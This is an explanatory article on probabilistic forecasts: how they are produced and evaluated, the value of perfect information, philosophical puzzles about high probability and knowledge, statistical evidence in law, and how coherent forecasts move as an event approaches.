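# Probabilistic forecasts and knowledge of the outcome: how forecasts sharpen, how calibration is measured, and what a high probability does not show

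## What does a probabilistic forecast say?

A probabilistic forecast gives a probability for each possible outcome of an event or, for a quantity such as temperature, a probability distribution over its possible values. The best-known example is the chance of rain, which first appeared in the mass media in the United States in 1965, according to *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow* (Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues, 2005). Probabilistic forecasts have since spread well beyond the weather. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) mentions the Bank of England's inflation report and financial firms' forecasts of portfolio risk. It argues that a forecast should show how much uncertainty remains, because forecasting reduces uncertainty but seldom removes it. Any procedure that turns present information into such a forecast counts as a predictive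 model, whether it is a computer program or a person's judgment.

Suppose a forecaster announces this evening that there is a 70% chance of rain tomorrow. This forecast is a probability distribution, with 70% on rain and 30% on a dry day. The outcome will be one or the other. The forecaster bases the distribution on an information set, which is everything they can use at the moment of the forecast. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, include data, expertise, theories and assumptions in this set. Tomorrow's outcome is not in it, so the 70% depends only on what the forecaster has to go on tonight and how they use it.

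Even a forecast this small needs a definition of its event. The National Weather Service's *Precipitation Probability*, a guide to American rain forecasts, defines the event as at least a hundredth of an inch of water at any given point in the forecast area within a stated period. The forecaster multiplies the probability of rain somewhere in the area by the share of the area it would cover. A forecaster who is 80% sure of showers over half the county gives a 40% chance of rain, and so does one who is 40% sure of rain over all of it.

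Many people misunderstand the percentage in a rain forecast. Gigerenzer and his co-authors asked 750 people in five cities what a 30% chance of rain tomorrow means. About two-thirds of the New Yorkers chose the meaning that meteorologists intend, which is that it rains on 30% of days like tomorrow. In Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens, the most common answer was that it will rain for 30% of the time. People who read the forecast this way think rain is certain, although the forecast leaves open whether it will rain at all.

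### One day, two correct probabilities

In symbols, the forecast is P(rain | I), the probability of rain given the information set I. Fissler and Holzmann (2022), in *Measurability of functionals and of ideal point forecasts*, define the ideal probabilistic forecast as the conditional distribution of the outcome given the information set. "Ideal" here means that the forecaster has made full and correct use of the information, however little there is.

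In an invented town, it rains on 34 of every 100 days. The barometer falls the evening before 40 of the 100 days, and it rains on 28 of those 40. It rains on only 6 of the other 60. Tonight the barometer is falling. A forecaster who has looked at it should give a 70% chance of rain tomorrow (28/40). A colleague who has only the town's rainfall records should give 34%, the base rate, which meteorologists call climatology. Neither has made a mistake, although their forecasts for the same day differ by 36 percentage points.

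Gneiting and Ranjan give a version of this for a continuous quantity. The outcome follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1, and μ varies from case to case as a standard normal variable. A forecaster who can observe μ should issue N(μ, 1), while one who can't observe it should issue the wider N(0, 2) every time, because the variance of μ adds to the variance of the outcome around μ. Each forecast is ideal relative to its forecaster's information set.

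The forecaster with the barometer still has a lower average error. With rain coded as 1 and a dry day as 0, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome averages about 0.22 over the long run for the base-rate forecaster and about 0.14 for the forecaster with the barometer. Holzmann and Eulert (2014), in *The role of the information set for forecasting*, prove that between ideal forecasts, a larger information set never gives a worse expected score. If the score is strictly proper, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score only by stating the probabilities they believe, the larger set gives a strictly better one unless the extra information is irrelevant to the outcome once the rest is known. The theorem covers only ideal forecasts, so it doesn't guarantee a better score to a real forecaster, who can misuse a barometer.

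A question like "what is the probability of rain tomorrow?" is incomplete until it specifies the information the forecast is based on. *Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction* (2026) has the forecaster declare this information set first, and defines every limit on achievable performance relative to it. If the set included tomorrow's rain-gauge reading, which nobody has tonight, the same formula would return 0% or 100%.

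### What a point forecast leaves out

A point forecast gives a single value, such as "rain" or "19 degrees", in place of the distribution. A forecaster who must name the likelier outcome will announce "rain" at both 51% and 99%, so the difference is lost. For a quantity such as temperature, the single value could be the mean, the median or some other summary of the distribution. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, points out that people who ask for a "best" prediction rarely specify which summary they want, and that forecasters may not all supply the same one.

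His simulation shows that the ranking of forecasters can depend on the choice of error measure. Three forecasters predict a volatile asset price one day ahead, 100,000 times. The statistician knows the process that generates the prices and its current variance, and always forecasts the true mean. The optimist forecasts 5 every day, and the pessimist forecasts 0.05. The statistician has a much lower mean squared error than the pessimist, 5.07 against 7.61, but the pessimist has a very slightly lower mean absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97.

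The statistician's knowledge is sound, but the median minimises expected absolute error, and in this lopsided distribution it is less than half the mean. A statistician who switches to the median scores 0.86 and beats everyone. Someone with the whole distribution can calculate whichever summary a user needs, but the user cannot recover the distribution from one unlabelled number.

### Where the numbers come from

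Weather services get their probabilities largely from ensembles. The atmosphere is chaotic, so small differences in its present state grow into large differences later, and no network of instruments measures the present state exactly. Meteorologists therefore take their best estimate of the current atmosphere and make many copies, each altered by about as much as the observations might be wrong. They run the weather model forward from each copy and count how many runs produce the event they are forecasting. ECMWF's *Fact sheet*, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, describes an ensemble of 51 runs, or members. One starts from the best available data. The other 50 start from perturbed versions of that data and also include small changes to the model. If 36 of the 51 produce rain over a town tomorrow, the raw forecast probability of rain there is 36/51, or about 70%.

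Every run is a calculation from tonight's observations. The Met Office's *Understanding ensemble forecasting*, a guide from the British weather service, describes a single forecast as "one possible future" and treats all the runs, or members, as equally likely. The 36 wet runs therefore don't show tomorrow's actual weather any more than the 15 dry runs do. Each member is a sample of what might happen, given what the observers know and do not know tonight.

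ECMWF's *Consideration of Probability*, a guide for forecasters, warns that agreement among all ensemble members does not make an outcome certain. It suggests probabilities such as 98–99% for an event that every member shows and 1–2% for one that none does. Fifty-one runs are a small sample, and they can share the faults of the model that produced them. The guide also notes that the percentage does not show the physical situation behind it. A 25% risk of frost may come from low cloud that could clear before dawn, or from arctic air that may or may not arrive.

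A statistical model can produce a probability distribution without simulation. Suppose a regression on past data predicts a high of 23°C tomorrow, and its past errors have followed a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 2°C. Centring that curve on 23°C gives the forecast distribution. The probability of a high above 25°C, one standard deviation up, is about 16%. The method assumes that tomorrow's error will come from the same distribution as past errors, which is usually reasonable but occasionally badly wrong.

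Weather services combine the two techniques, because raw ensembles tend to be overconfident: by ECMWF's account their low probabilities are often too low and their high ones too high. Kocsis and Baran (2026), in *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, apply a standard correction to wind-speed forecasts for more than 9,000 weather stations. They replace the 50 perturbed members with a single bell curve, cut off at zero because wind speed cannot be negative. Its two parameters follow from the ensemble:

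μ = a + b² × (ensemble mean)

σ² = c² + d² × (ensemble variance)

They choose the values of a, b, c and d that score best on recent pairs of forecasts and observations. When the ensemble's members disagree more, the curve is wider, and past performance determines how much wider. Kocsis and Baran applied the procedure to both ECMWF's physics-based ensemble and its newer AI ensemble, which learns from data and has been in regular operation since July 2025. Before correction, the physics-based forecasts were clearly better. Correction improved both and closed much of the gap.

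In many organisations, a person then adjusts the result. *Choice under uncertainty*, a chapter of a forecasting textbook, cites a survey in which 55% of professional forecasters combined statistical methods with judgment, 29% used statistical methods alone, and 16% used judgment alone.

Prediction markets produce probabilities through trading. A contract pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. If the price is 70 cents, a trader who thinks the event is 80% likely expects to gain 10 cents per contract and has a reason to buy, which pushes the price up. A trader who thinks it is 60% likely has a reason to sell. People read the price at which trading settles as the probability of the event. This is only approximate, because fees, attitudes to risk and how much money each trader has also affect the price. There may be no trader who believes the probability is 70%.

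Pooling opinions also has a limit. Gneiting and Ranjan observe that the best way to combine several forecasters would be to merge their information sets and compute one conditional distribution. In practice, experts share their probabilities but not their evidence, sometimes because they can't put it into words. A market price similarly gives a probability without the evidence behind it, though traders can publish their reasons.

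To get a forecast from a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, users supply a question and perhaps some recent news articles, and ask for a probability. The model generates a passage of reasoning that ends in a figure, such as 70%. Users often repeat the request several times and average the answers. The model's information set is what it learned in training plus the documents supplied. The figure need not be based on a count of simulated futures or a curve of past errors, so only a comparison with outcomes can show whether events given 70% in this way happen about 70% of the time.

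### Belief or chance

Philosophers distinguish two things that "70%" might mean. It may be a degree of belief, roughly the odds at which the forecaster would be willing to bet, or it may be a chance, a feature of the world that would exist even if nobody had ever made a forecast. For example, once a tossed coin has landed under someone's hand, its chance of being heads is either 0 or 1, but 50% is still the sensible degree of belief for anyone who has not looked.

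Ensemble forecasts fit the first reading better. The Met Office guide says that exact starting conditions and a perfect model would always give a perfect forecast. If so, the spread of the ensemble members measures the limits of the observations and the model. A later section discusses determinism and whether the world itself also contains chance.

Working forecasters can mostly do without settling what a probability is. In the framework of Gneiting and colleagues, nature picks a distribution on each occasion and draws the outcome from it, and the ideal forecaster's distribution is the same as nature's. But nature's distribution "remains hypothetical", so they judge forecasters only on the forecasts and outcomes, which are all that anyone can observe. Gigerenzer and colleagues found something similar among meteorologists, who have defined the probability of rain in several ways, including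 as betting odds, but check their forecasts against rainy days in much the same way.

The choice of reading does matter when someone asks whether further evidence could change the forecast. If 70% reflects what the forecaster doesn't know, a better satellite might change it to 95% or 10%, but if it is an irreducible chance, no instrument available tonight will change it. The belief reading also allows probabilities for matters that are already fixed but still unknown, like the coin under the hand.

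On either reading, a good forecast needs two qualities, calibration and sharpness. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so that it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. Sharpness is how concentrated the forecasts are, regardless of the outcomes. Gneiting and colleagues set the aim of maximising sharpness subject to calibration, and much of the field has adopted it.

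In the invented town, the colleague who gives a 34% chance of rain every day is calibrated but not sharp, so the forecasts are little help in deciding whether to carry an umbrella. The barometer-watcher, who gives 70% on some days and 10% on the rest, is also calibrated, and sharper. A third forecaster might give 100% whenever the barometer falls and 0% otherwise. Those forecasts are as sharp as possible, but they are not calibrated, because the town stays dry on three in ten of the days given 100%.

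## What does knowing the outcome add to a high probability?

Decision theorists measure what certainty adds to a forecast by asking how much a person should pay to know the outcome. Suppose a fruit grower can spend $20 to fully protect a crop against frost tonight, and frost would do $100 of damage to an unprotected crop. Leaving the crop unprotected costs, on average, $100 times the probability of frost, so the grower should protect it whenever that probability exceeds 20%.

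On nights with a 30% chance of frost, going without protection costs 30 on average, so the grower does best to protect every time and pay 20. If someone reliably told the grower each evening whether frost would come, the grower would pay 20 on three nights in ten and nothing on the other seven, an average of 6. Knowing the outcome beforehand would save an average of 14 a night, which is the most the grower should pay for it.

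In general, if protection costs C, an unprotected loss is L (larger than C) and the probability is p:

value of perfect information = min(C, pL) − pC

The first term is the average cost of the better policy for someone who has only the probability, and the second is the average cost for someone who knows the outcome.

| Chance of frost | Average cost with the probability alone | Average cost with the outcome known | Value of perfect information |
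|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 5% | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 20% | 20 | 4 | 16 |
| 30% | 20 | 6 | 14 |
| 70% | 20 | 14 | 6 |
| 99% | 20 | 19.8 | 0.2 |

Perfect information is worth most when the forecast probability is 20%, because the two policies then cost the same. At 99% it is worth almost nothing, because the grower will protect the crop anyway and knowing the outcome would save the 20 on only one night in a hundred.

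The general theory goes back to Ronald Howard's paper *Information Value Theory* (1966). Gross's *Value of Information*, a set of engineering lectures, describes the source of perfect information as a clairvoyant, an expert whose forecasts are always correct. Howard's example was a company bidding for a contract, which *The Fair Price to Pay a Spy* retells for the paper's fiftieth anniversary. In a simple version, the company's costs are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, in millions, and the lowest rival bid anywhere between 0 and 2. The company's best bid is 1.25, for an expected profit of about 0.28. Information that could not change the company's decision would be worth nothing, and learning its own costs beforehand would add only about 0.01 because its bid would change little. Learning the lowest rival bid would double the expected profit.

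Meteorologists measure the value of real forecasts on a scale between the base rate and perfect forecasts. *Economic Value of Weather Forecasts*, from the American weather service's modelling centre (NCEP), sets the base rate at 0 and perfect forecasts at 1. Suppose that rain does the damage in the invented town, where it rains on 34 days in 100, and that protection again costs 20 and unprotected damage 100. Someone with only the base rate should protect every day, at a cost of 20 a day. Someone who protects only when the barometer falls pays 14 a day on average, including the losses on the six wet days in 100 that the barometer misses. Someone with perfect forecasts would pay 6.8. The barometer therefore saves 6 of a possible 13.2, a value of about 0.45.

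In *Predictability and economic value*, Richardson uses the same kind of model to explore how the benefit varies between users. If protection in the town cost only 5, residents should protect whether the chance of rain is 10% or 70%, so the barometer would be worth nothing to them. A single measure of accuracy, such as the Brier score, therefore cannot give a forecast's value to every user. This is also a reason to publish the probability instead of a yes or no. The meteorologist Daniel Wilks argues that probabilities keep the forecaster's job separate from the decision maker's, because each user can apply their own threshold.

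### Planning for the likeliest outcome

At a 30% chance of frost, the most likely outcome is no frost. A grower who plans only for that outcome leaves the crop unprotected and loses 30 on average instead of paying 20 for protection. Planning only for the most likely outcome is a bigger mistake when the plan depends on several things going right.

Suppose a product launch has ten steps, each with an independent 90% chance of success. Success is the most likely result at every step, and ten successes are the most likely of the 1,024 possible combinations. The probability of ten successes is 0.9^10, or about 35%. Exactly one failure is slightly more likely, at 39%, because it could happen at any of the ten steps. A manager who prepares only for ten successes will be unprepared about two times in three.

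The multiplication is correct only if the steps are independent. If all ten rely on one supplier, and so succeed or fail together, the chance of complete success is 90%. If exactly one of the ten always fails, the chance is zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) describes how a calculation that ignored this condition was used in the English trial of Sally Clark for murdering her two infant sons. A paediatrician put the chance of one sudden infant death in a family like hers at 1 in 8,543, then squared it to get 1 in 73 million for two. But shared genes or surroundings could have made a second death much more likely after the first. The jury convicted Clark, and an appeal court later overturned the verdict.

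### The lottery paradox

If exactly one of ten steps fails each time, the steps are like lottery tickets, with the failing step as the winning ticket. Philosophers use lotteries to argue that a high probability is not knowledge, even if it is useful for decisions.

In a fair lottery with a million tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 99.9999% chance of losing, yet few people would say before the draw that a ticket's holder knows it will lose. After the draw, when the holder hears the winning number on the news, she does seem to know that her ticket lost. But newsreaders make mistakes and listeners mishear, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* points out. If the chance of such an error is more than one in a million, the belief that counts as knowledge is less probable than the one that doesn't. Lewis (1996), in *Elusive knowledge*, argues that the holder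 can't know before the draw that the ticket will lose, however many losing tickets there are. By contrast, Hill and Schechter, in *Hawthorne's Lottery Puzzle and the Nature of Belief*, are tempted to say that one can know that a losing ticket in a lottery of ten million will lose.

In 1961 the philosopher Henry Kyburg used a lottery to raise a related problem about rational belief. Suppose it is rational to believe anything that is at least 99% probable. In a fair lottery with 100 tickets and exactly one winner, it is then rational to believe that ticket 1 will lose, that ticket 2 will lose, and so on up to ticket 100. It also seems that if it is rational to believe each of two things, it is rational to believe both together. If we apply this principle, which philosophers call agglomeration, repeatedly, it becomes rational to believe that all 100 tickets will lose. But it is also rational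 to believe that one of them will win, so it is rational to believe a contradiction.

Kyburg kept the threshold and gave up agglomeration. He had support from a case without a lottery, in which a careful author believes every statement in their book but also believes, from experience of other books, that it contains a mistake. Isaac Levi, another philosopher of probability, thought instead that people should suspend judgement about a fair lottery. Olsson's *Levi and the Lottery* (2006) opens with Kyburg's and Levi's opposing declarations. Nelkin, in *The lottery paradox, knowledge and rationality*, also argues that it is not rational to believe a given ticket will lose, because the evidence is merely statistical.

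The contradiction arises when someone rounds 99% up to believing that each ticket will lose, and then reasons from that belief. A forecaster who keeps saying "99%" avoids it, because each ticket can have a 99% chance of losing while the expected number of losers is 99 and the chance that all 100 lose is zero.

### The cost of denying knowledge

If the ticket holder doesn't know that the ticket will lose, much everyday knowledge is in doubt too. The University of Notre Dame's course notes *lottery paradox* reproduce an example from the philosopher John Hawthorne. People of modest means will readily say they know they won't have enough money for an African safari in the near future, and their friends will agree. But a large lottery win would pay for a safari, so if they know they won't be able to afford one, it seems they must also know they won't win the lottery. This reasoning relies on closure,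 the principle that someone who knows one thing, and knows that a second follows from it, is in a position to know the second.

The lottery problem also applies to everyday beliefs. *Knowledge and Lotteries*, a review of Hawthorne's 2004 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, credits Jonathan Vogel with extending it to them. Parking a car is like entering a lottery in which a few cars are stolen, and being alive is like entering one in which a few people die of a heart attack tomorrow. If a small chance of error rules out knowledge, nobody knows where their parked car is or that they will be at work tomorrow. A theory that says ticket holders don't know their tickets will lose must either accept this or explain how the lottery is different.

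Some philosophers propose that knowledge must be sensitive to the truth, meaning that the person would not hold the belief if it were false. This condition correctly separates the two lottery beliefs. If the ticket had won, the news would have given its number, and the holder would not believe that it had lost. But before the draw, the holder of the winning ticket has the same grounds for expecting to lose as everyone else.

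If knowledge strictly requires sensitivity, though, hardly any forecast could be knowledge, however well founded. Forecasters gather their evidence before the event, and that evidence would ordinarily be the same if the event turned out differently. Sensitivity also conflicts with closure. People's belief that they have hands is sensitive, since they would normally notice if they had none. If they have hands, it follows that they aren't handless beings deceived by a demon, but their belief that they aren't is not sensitive, because the demon's victims would believe it too. Fred Dretske accepted that people know they have hands without knowing that there is no such deception, and gave up closure. Lewis thinks Dretske noticed something real but explained it wrongly.

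A rival proposal is that knowledge must be safe, meaning that the belief could not easily have been false. The belief that a particular lottery ticket will lose looks unsafe, because the ticket would have won if the balls had fallen slightly differently. But "easily" is hard to define. If a belief is unsafe whenever it is false in even one nearby possibility, then the belief that a healthy colleague will be at work tomorrow is also unsafe, because an accident at a crossing is no more remote a possibility than a winning draw. If a belief is unsafe only when it is false in a large share of nearby possibilities, then the belief that the ticket will lose is extremely safe, and safety no longer explains why people refuse to call it knowledge.

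Lewis makes knowledge depend on the conversation. On his definition, people know something if their evidence rules out every possibility in which it is false, except those that the speakers are properly ignoring. Speakers can never properly ignore what is actually the case, or anything that saliently resembles it. One lottery ticket will win, and any other ticket's winning resembles that outcome in this way, so nobody can properly ignore the possibility that their own ticket will win.

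Merely mentioning a possibility also stops speakers from ignoring it. Lewis gives the example of "poor Bill", who spends all his spare cash on gambling machines, horse races and the lottery. Friends who pity him can truly say they know he will never be rich. But once one of them mentions that he might win the lottery, they no longer know it.

This view preserves most everyday knowledge of the future, but Hawthorne objects that it breaks the connection between knowing and asserting. Suppose Bob, in a relaxed conversation, properly asserts something on good evidence. Sue, in a conversation with stricter standards, can truly say that Bob doesn't know it. By her standards, Bob has properly asserted something he doesn't know, although people ordinarily think it improper to do that.

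Hawthorne leans towards the view that the standards for knowledge depend on the believer's situation, including what they have at stake and which possibilities of error they have in mind. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, this is hard to reconcile with an example set in an airport. Smith, Mary and John all have the same itinerary, which lists a stop in Chicago, but Mary and John have much more at stake. On Hawthorne's view, Smith might know that the plane stops there while Mary and John do not, although their evidence is equally good. In both Lewis's theory and Hawthorne's, someone could stop knowing an outcome while its probability stayed at 99%.

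Sarah Moss argues in her 2018 book *Probabilistic Knowledge* that probabilistic beliefs can themselves be knowledge. Easwaran's review, which has the same title, gives the example of a person looking for a restaurant. This person can know that the restaurant is probably to the left without knowing that it is to the left, and knowing this is enough to make walking to the right irrational. By the same reasoning, the ticket holder can know that the ticket will very probably lose, and a forecaster can know that rain is likely.

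The main worry about Moss's theory is that people can know only what is true, and it is unclear what could make it true that a restaurant is probably to the left when it is either to the left or to the right. (A later section covers whether "it will rain tomorrow" is already true tonight.) Moss answers with a form of expressivism, roughly the view that "probably" expresses the speaker's uncertainty and does not describe a further fact. Strictly speaking, she holds, a person knows an outcome only if they leave open no possibility in which it fails to happen. She treats most everyday claims to know as loose speech, like saying that a meeting starts at exactly three o'clock. A forecaster who gives an outcome a 99% probability may therefore know that probability but, strictly speaking, does not know the outcome.

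### Statistical evidence in court

Courts do not treat all equally probable claims alike. In *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012) begin with the example of a bus that has caused harm. If an eyewitness who is right about 70% of the time says the bus belonged to the Blue Bus Company, courts are willing to base a finding on that testimony. They are much more reluctant if the only evidence is that the company runs 70% of the buses in the area, even though the probability may be the same and an ordinary civil claim requires only a probability above 50%. Philosophers based the example partly on *Smith v. Rapid Transit*, a 1945 Massachusetts case.

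In a criminal version, a hundred prisoners are exercising in a yard when 99 of them attack and kill a guard. Nobody can tell which one took no part, so a prisoner picked at random is 99% likely to be guilty. Suppose that convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one. By the reasoning of the frost example, the court should then convict whenever the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%, so it should convict this prisoner. Most people still think the evidence does not prove guilt. If the court convicted all hundred on the same evidence, it would be certain that one of its verdicts was wrong, as in Kyburg's lottery.

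Enoch and his co-authors explain the difference by sensitivity. If another company's bus had caused the harm, the eyewitness would probably have said so, but Blue Bus would still run 70% of the buses. The accident caused the eyewitness's report but not the market share, which existed beforehand. A forecast is like the market share because its evidence also comes before the event. A model that merely recalls a result from its training data is more like the eyewitness, which is one reason to distinguish recall from forecasting.

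Other scholars make a similar point with likelihood ratios, which compare how probable the evidence is if the company is responsible with how probable it is if not. For the witness, the ratio is 70 to 30, or about 2.3. For the market share, it appears to be 1, so on this argument market share has no value as evidence, however high a probability it supports. Legal Probabilism notes Christian Dahlman's reply that, on plausible assumptions, the ratio for purely statistical evidence is well above 1.

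Even if knowledge requires sensitivity, it doesn't follow that the law should. In *Sensitivity, safety, and the law*, Enoch and Spectre (2019) defend sensitivity against Michael Pardo, who thinks the legally relevant property is safety, but they doubt that theories of knowledge should settle legal policy at all. A more practical reason for the law to require sensitivity is its effect on incentives. Suppose 1,000 people attend a rodeo and only 499 have paid. If the organisers could win a lawsuit against any spectator on those figures alone, people who paid would be as exposed to a lawsuit as people who didn't, so the threat would give nobody a reason to pay.

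Defenders of statistical evidence argue that using it makes courts more accurate. If one company runs 80% of the buses and causes 80% of the accidents without a witness, a court that always finds against it will be wrong in 20 such cases out of 100, while a court that always dismisses the claim will be wrong in 80. They add that eyewitnesses are often unreliable, so the preference for them may be a bias. This argument is strong if the aim is to get as many cases right as possible, but weaker if the court must also be fair to the particular defendant, because the company would lose every such case, including those in which another company's bus was to blame.

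Courts have sometimes accepted evidence that is largely statistical. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a California court used market shares to divide liability among makers of a drug that had caused cancer, because nobody could establish which of them had made the drug in the claimant's case. Some American appeal courts have upheld convictions that rest almost entirely on a DNA match from a database search. A Missouri judge found such evidence sufficient when the chance that someone else was the source was one in a quintillion and the location, quantity and type of the material ruled out casual contact. Philosophers disagree about whether such a match resembles the prisoner case. The two differ in at least one important way, because the test would almost certainly not have matched the defendant if someone else had left the material.

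On Moss's account, legal proof requires knowledge, and a moral or legal norm explains why statistics about a group are not enough. In Easwaran's illustration, someone can know that a bird is yellow from the fact that 90% of birds with its call are yellow. But they cannot know that a particular spectator stole a seat at the rodeo from the fact that 90% of the spectators did, because they ought to consider that this person may have behaved differently from the rest. Smartt (2020) argues in *Reconsidering the rule of consideration* that Moss's account depends crucially on this norm, and rejects the account.

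The problem of a chain of likely steps also arises when a court combines separate findings. Suppose a claimant must prove two independent facts and establishes each with a probability of 70%. Each passes the civil threshold of 50%, but the probability that both are true is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%. Common-law courts arguably treat the whole claim as proved once each part is. Hunt and Mostyn (2019) defend probabilistic reasoning in two English family cases against criticism from the Court of Appeal. They argue that the laws of probability help fact-finders avoid unjust contradictions, but do not claim that such reasoning is sufficient for good fact-finding, or even necessary.

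Lewis thought that jurors must decide how strongly they should believe that the accused is guilty and whether they should vote to convict, but need not decide whether they know it. In the prisoner case, the vote is still difficult after the jurors have settled on 99%, because they must also decide whether a probability that applies equally to all hundred prisoners is a good enough reason to punish this one.

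## How should a forecast move as an event approaches?

The jurors in the prisoner case have to decide on the evidence they have, but a forecaster usually expects more, such as another satellite image or another poll, and will revise the forecast when it arrives. Even before anyone knows what the new evidence will be, the rules of probability limit how the forecast can change in response.

In the invented town, the forecaster with only the rainfall records gives a 34% chance of rain tomorrow. Suppose this forecaster will check the barometer in an hour. There is a 40% chance that it will be falling, which would raise the forecast to 70%, and a 60% chance that it won't be, which would lower the forecast to 10%. The average of the two possible forecasts, weighted by their chances, is 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 10%, or 34%. This average has to equal the present forecast because the barometer only sorts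 the same 34 wet days in 100 into two groups.

The same holds for any evidence. If e₁, e₂ and so on are all the things the forecaster might learn, then

P(rain) = P(e₁) × P(rain | e₁) + P(e₂) × P(rain | e₂) + …

The left side is the present forecast. Each P(rain | e) on the right is the forecast after learning e, so the right side is the expected value of the later forecast. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. Clayton (2019), in *Election predictions are arbitrage-free*, shows that forecasts have this property if each one is the conditional probability of the event given the information at the time, and no information is lost between forecasts. A forecaster who expects to give 40% on average tomorrow should therefore give 40% tonight.

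A forecast can be more likely to rise than to fall even when its expected change is zero. The product launch with ten independent steps has a 35% chance of complete success at the start. If the first step succeeds, the forecast rises to 39%, and if it fails, the forecast drops to zero. The first step has a 90% chance of success, so the manager can be 90% sure that the next revision will be upward. But the rise would be about 4 points and the fall 35, so the expected change is still zero.

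The mathematician Bruno de Finetti supported the rule with a betting argument. In an example from Nautilus' *Nassim Taleb's Case Against Nate Silver Is Bad Math*, a forecaster on Monday gives a 40% chance that Tuesday will be cloudy and a 30% chance that it will be cloudy and rainy. If the forecaster will buy or sell $1 bets at these prices, then once clouds appear, the only consistent price for a bet on rain is 30/40, or 75 cents.

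Suppose the forecaster would charge 60 cents instead. A bettor can sell the forecaster a bet on "cloudy and rainy" for 30 cents, spend 24 cents on six-tenths of a bet on "cloudy", and have 6 cents left. If Tuesday is clear, neither bet pays anything. If it is cloudy, the second bet pays 60 cents, which buys a bet on rain that covers whatever the bettor owes. The bettor keeps the 6 cents in any weather, a riskless profit that traders call an arbitrage.

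The martingale property holds relative to the forecaster's own information, so a neighbour who has already seen the barometer falling can know that the forecast is about to rise from 34% to 70%.

### Uncertainty falls on average

If a forecast gives a yes-or-no event a probability of p, the variance of the outcome is p(1 − p), which measures the remaining uncertainty. The variance is highest at 50%, where it is 0.25, and is zero at 0% and 100%. In the invented town, looking at the barometer lowers the variance on average from about 0.22 to 0.14, which are also the average squared errors of the two forecasters there. More information never raises the expected variance under a coherent forecast, and lowers it whenever the information might change the forecast.

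A piece of news can still raise the variance of the outcome. If a candidate has a 90% chance of winning and a scandal cuts this to 50%, the variance rises from 0.09 to 0.25. The forecaster has learned something important and is now less sure of the result.

Suppose the forecaster knew that an inquiry would report that day, and that it would either lower the candidate's chance of winning to 50% or make victory certain. A forecast of 90% then implies a 20% chance of the bad report and an 80% chance of the good one. The expected variance after the report is 0.2 × 0.25, or 0.05, compared with 0.09 before it. The forecaster was right to expect the report to reduce the uncertainty, although the report was bad and raised the variance to 0.25.

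### How much movement to expect

Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, turned these facts into a rule about how much a forecast should move. They measure movement by squaring each revision and adding up the squares. For a coherent forecaster,

expected movement = expected reduction in p(1 − p)

The proof takes one line of algebra. When a forecast changes from p to q, its squared movement minus the reduction in variance equals (2p − 1)(p − q). The forecaster already knows p, and the martingale property makes the expected value of p − q zero, so the expected difference is also zero. Adding up the revisions extends the result to any period.

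Suppose a forecast starts at 50%, moves to either 70% or 30% with equal chances, and then goes to 0% or 100% when the outcome is known. The first revision is 20 points either way, which squared is 0.2², or 0.04. From 70%, there is a 70% chance of a 30-point rise and a 30% chance of a 70-point fall, so the expected square of the second revision is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, or 0.21. The calculation from 30% gives the same answer. The two squares add up to 0.25, the variance of the outcome at the starting forecast of 50%.

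A forecast that jumped straight from 50% to 0% or 100% would also have a movement of 0.25. In general, if the forecaster eventually learns the outcome, expected movement over the whole period equals the starting variance, however the information arrives. Movement on individual paths can be lower or higher. For example, the path 50%, 70%, 100% has a movement of 0.13, while 50%, 70%, 0% has 0.53. The rule applies to the sum of the squared changes. It doesn't hold for the sum of their sizes, because a forecast that moves in tiny steps can travel any distance back and forth before the outcome is known.

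Augenblick and Rabin's 2019 manuscript begins with Abigail, whose estimate of the chance that the Republicans will win the next presidential election goes from 35% to 54%, then to 78%, then down to 44%. Her movement so far, measured as the sum of the squared changes, is about 0.21. That is nearly as much as a rational forecaster who starts at 35% should expect by the time the result is known (0.23), yet she is now more uncertain than when she started. A rational forecaster could have one such run of news, but would rarely have many.

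Even a single series of forecasts can move too much to be plausibly coherent. If a coherent forecast starts at 50%, its total movement has at most a 5% chance of exceeding about 2.07, and simulations suggest that the true cutoff is nearer 1.3. Reaching 2.07 would take more than 200 revisions of ten points each. But very little movement in a single series does not prove that the forecasts are incoherent. If a politician will lose only by making a gaffe, and could make one on any day, the forecast chance of winning rises very slightly each day without one. If the gaffe never comes, the total movement may be almost zero.

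### Where the forecast ends up

The French mathematician Paul Lévy proved that if a forecaster's information keeps accumulating and eventually reveals the outcome, then with probability 1 a coherent forecast converges to 1 if the event happens and to 0 if it doesn't. If the information never reveals the outcome, the forecast still converges, but it may converge to a value between 0 and 1.

Cripps's *Divisible Updating* adds that beliefs converge on the truth only if the forecaster's model is correctly specified. A forecaster who starts by giving zero probability to what actually happens can't recover by applying the rules of probability, because updating on any evidence multiplies that zero and leaves it at zero.

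The forecaster learns the outcome only at the end of this process. Suppose the barometer falls on two evenings in the invented town, and the forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain each time. One forecast will end at 100% and the other at 0%, but both are based on the same reading. The forecaster can't tell which evening will bring rain. If that were possible, the two forecasts should already differ.

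### When a 90% forecast fails

The forecast contains no advance information about where it will end, so it can come close to certainty and then reverse. The martingale property determines exactly how often this happens for a coherent forecast that starts at 50% and moves without jumps.

If 900 events have such forecasts and 450 of them happen, the forecasts for all 450 must pass through 90% on the way to 100%. Forecasts that reach 90% must also be right 90% of the time, so these 450 events are 90% of those whose forecasts reach that level. That makes 500 events in total, 50 of which don't happen. One in nine of the 450 events that don't happen therefore had a forecast of 90% at some point.

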